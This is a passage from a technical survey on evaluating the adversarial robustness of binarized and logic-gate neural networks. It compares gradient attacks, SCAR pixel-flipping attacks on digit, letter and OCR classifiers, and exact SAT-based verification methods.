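| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53 | 47.32 | 38.49 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67 | 8.57 | 1.94 | 0.03 |
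| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69 | 78.01 | 59.26 | 0.01 |

When only the weights are binary, the network has no thresholds between input and output, so PGD needs no surrogate gradient and its failure must have another cause. In the networks with binary activations, rescaling the scores was enough to make the attack succeed, so the surrogate gradients through the thresholds must already have been good enough. Restarting the attack 20 times helped much less, because restarting doesn't change the scale of the scores.

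Rescaling made little difference to adversarially trained networks. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 with binary weights fell only from 41.34% to 40.76%, so saturated scores accounted for little of its measured robustness. A fixed factor of 0.1 weakened the attack and left accuracy at 54.22%.

On a network with five layers of 100 units, rescaled PGD also beat IProp at every limit tested. This does not explain why FGSM lost to IProp in 2018, because Khalil's team describes its FGSM as maximising the difference between two raw scores, which does not saturate. Contrary to the early claims, a later benchmark, *ARBiBench* (2023), found binarized networks clearly less robust than ordinary ones against white-box attacks on CIFAR-10.

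All these experiments used greyscale or colour images, but cross-entropy can saturate in the same way on binary inputs. If the gradient is all zeros, an attacker should check the scores before changing the surrogate.

### Flipping pixels by trial

On black-and-white images, an attacker can skip gradients and measure the effect of flipping each pixel. SCAR, the attack by Balkanski and colleagues, flips the pixel that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, then repeats. To run the model fewer times, it first tries the neighbours of the last flipped pixel and any pixels that had a large effect in the previous round. Otherwise it tries only pixels on the edge between black and white areas, where changes are also harder to see.

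The team compared SCAR with two other attacks that need no gradients. SimBA flips random pixels and keeps the flips that lower confidence. Pointwise adds random noise until the model is wrong, then undoes as many flips as it can. The flip budget was a fifth of the average number of foreground pixels per character.

| Attack | Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters |
|---|---|---|
| SimBA | about 40% | about 65% |
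| Pointwise | about 85% | about 98% |
| SCAR | close to 100% | close to 100% |

A simpler version of SCAR that tests every pixel fooled the digit classifier on 80% of images by flipping at most seven of their 784 pixels. On Tesseract, one flip per word was enough to turn about half of 100 printed words into other English words, though Pointwise had the highest overall success rate there. An attack that included SCAR also made commercial check-reading software misread 19 of 111 checks. To succeed, the attack had to make the software read the same wrong amount in both the digits and the words.

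Balkanski's team argued that gradient attacks would flip too many pixels, but did not test one. Their results can still be used to judge gradient attacks. If a gradient attack needed 50 flips on the same digit classifier, the cause would more likely be its surrogate or rounding rule than the model's robustness.

### Exact answers for small models

Trial-and-error search can find a successful attack, but only an exact method can prove that none exists. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) compared PGD with bounds from a mixed-integer solver on ordinary networks trained to be provably robust. Correcting for problems such as zero loss and non-differentiable points changed the measured accuracy by 0.58 to 1.61 percentage points and, in the best case, brought it within 0.46 points of the proven bound.

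SAT solvers, which decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, can also check binarized networks. Each threshold unit becomes a rule such as "on if at least five of these inputs are on". The solver either finds a successful attack or proves none exists. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, built a solver that handles such counting rules directly. It checked binarized image classifiers 338 to 2,441 times faster than a leading exact method checked ordinary networks of the same design. *BDD4BNN* (2021) also counts the adversarial bit strings within a given number of flips.

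Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, applied a SAT solver to networks made entirely of two-input logic gates. The networks' inputs use thermometer and one-hot codes, and the SAT formula includes the rules for both, so any counterexample is a valid input. In one test, they checked whether changing only a person's recorded gender or ethnicity could change a confident prediction. The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates. The solver finished within eight hours for every model except those with more than 100 gates per layer on a credit dataset, which had the most features. The team did not run a gradient attack for comparison.

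Exact methods are unlikely to become fast for every model. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deciding whether some bit string makes a binarized network produce a chosen output is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every such network would also solve every SAT problem quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

An evaluator with a large model can train a small version of it and compare the surrogate attack's results with the exact answer for that version. If the attack misses many adversarial inputs on the small model, its failures on the large model are weak evidence of robustness. Success on the small model is less informative, because surrogate errors can build up over the large model's additional layers.
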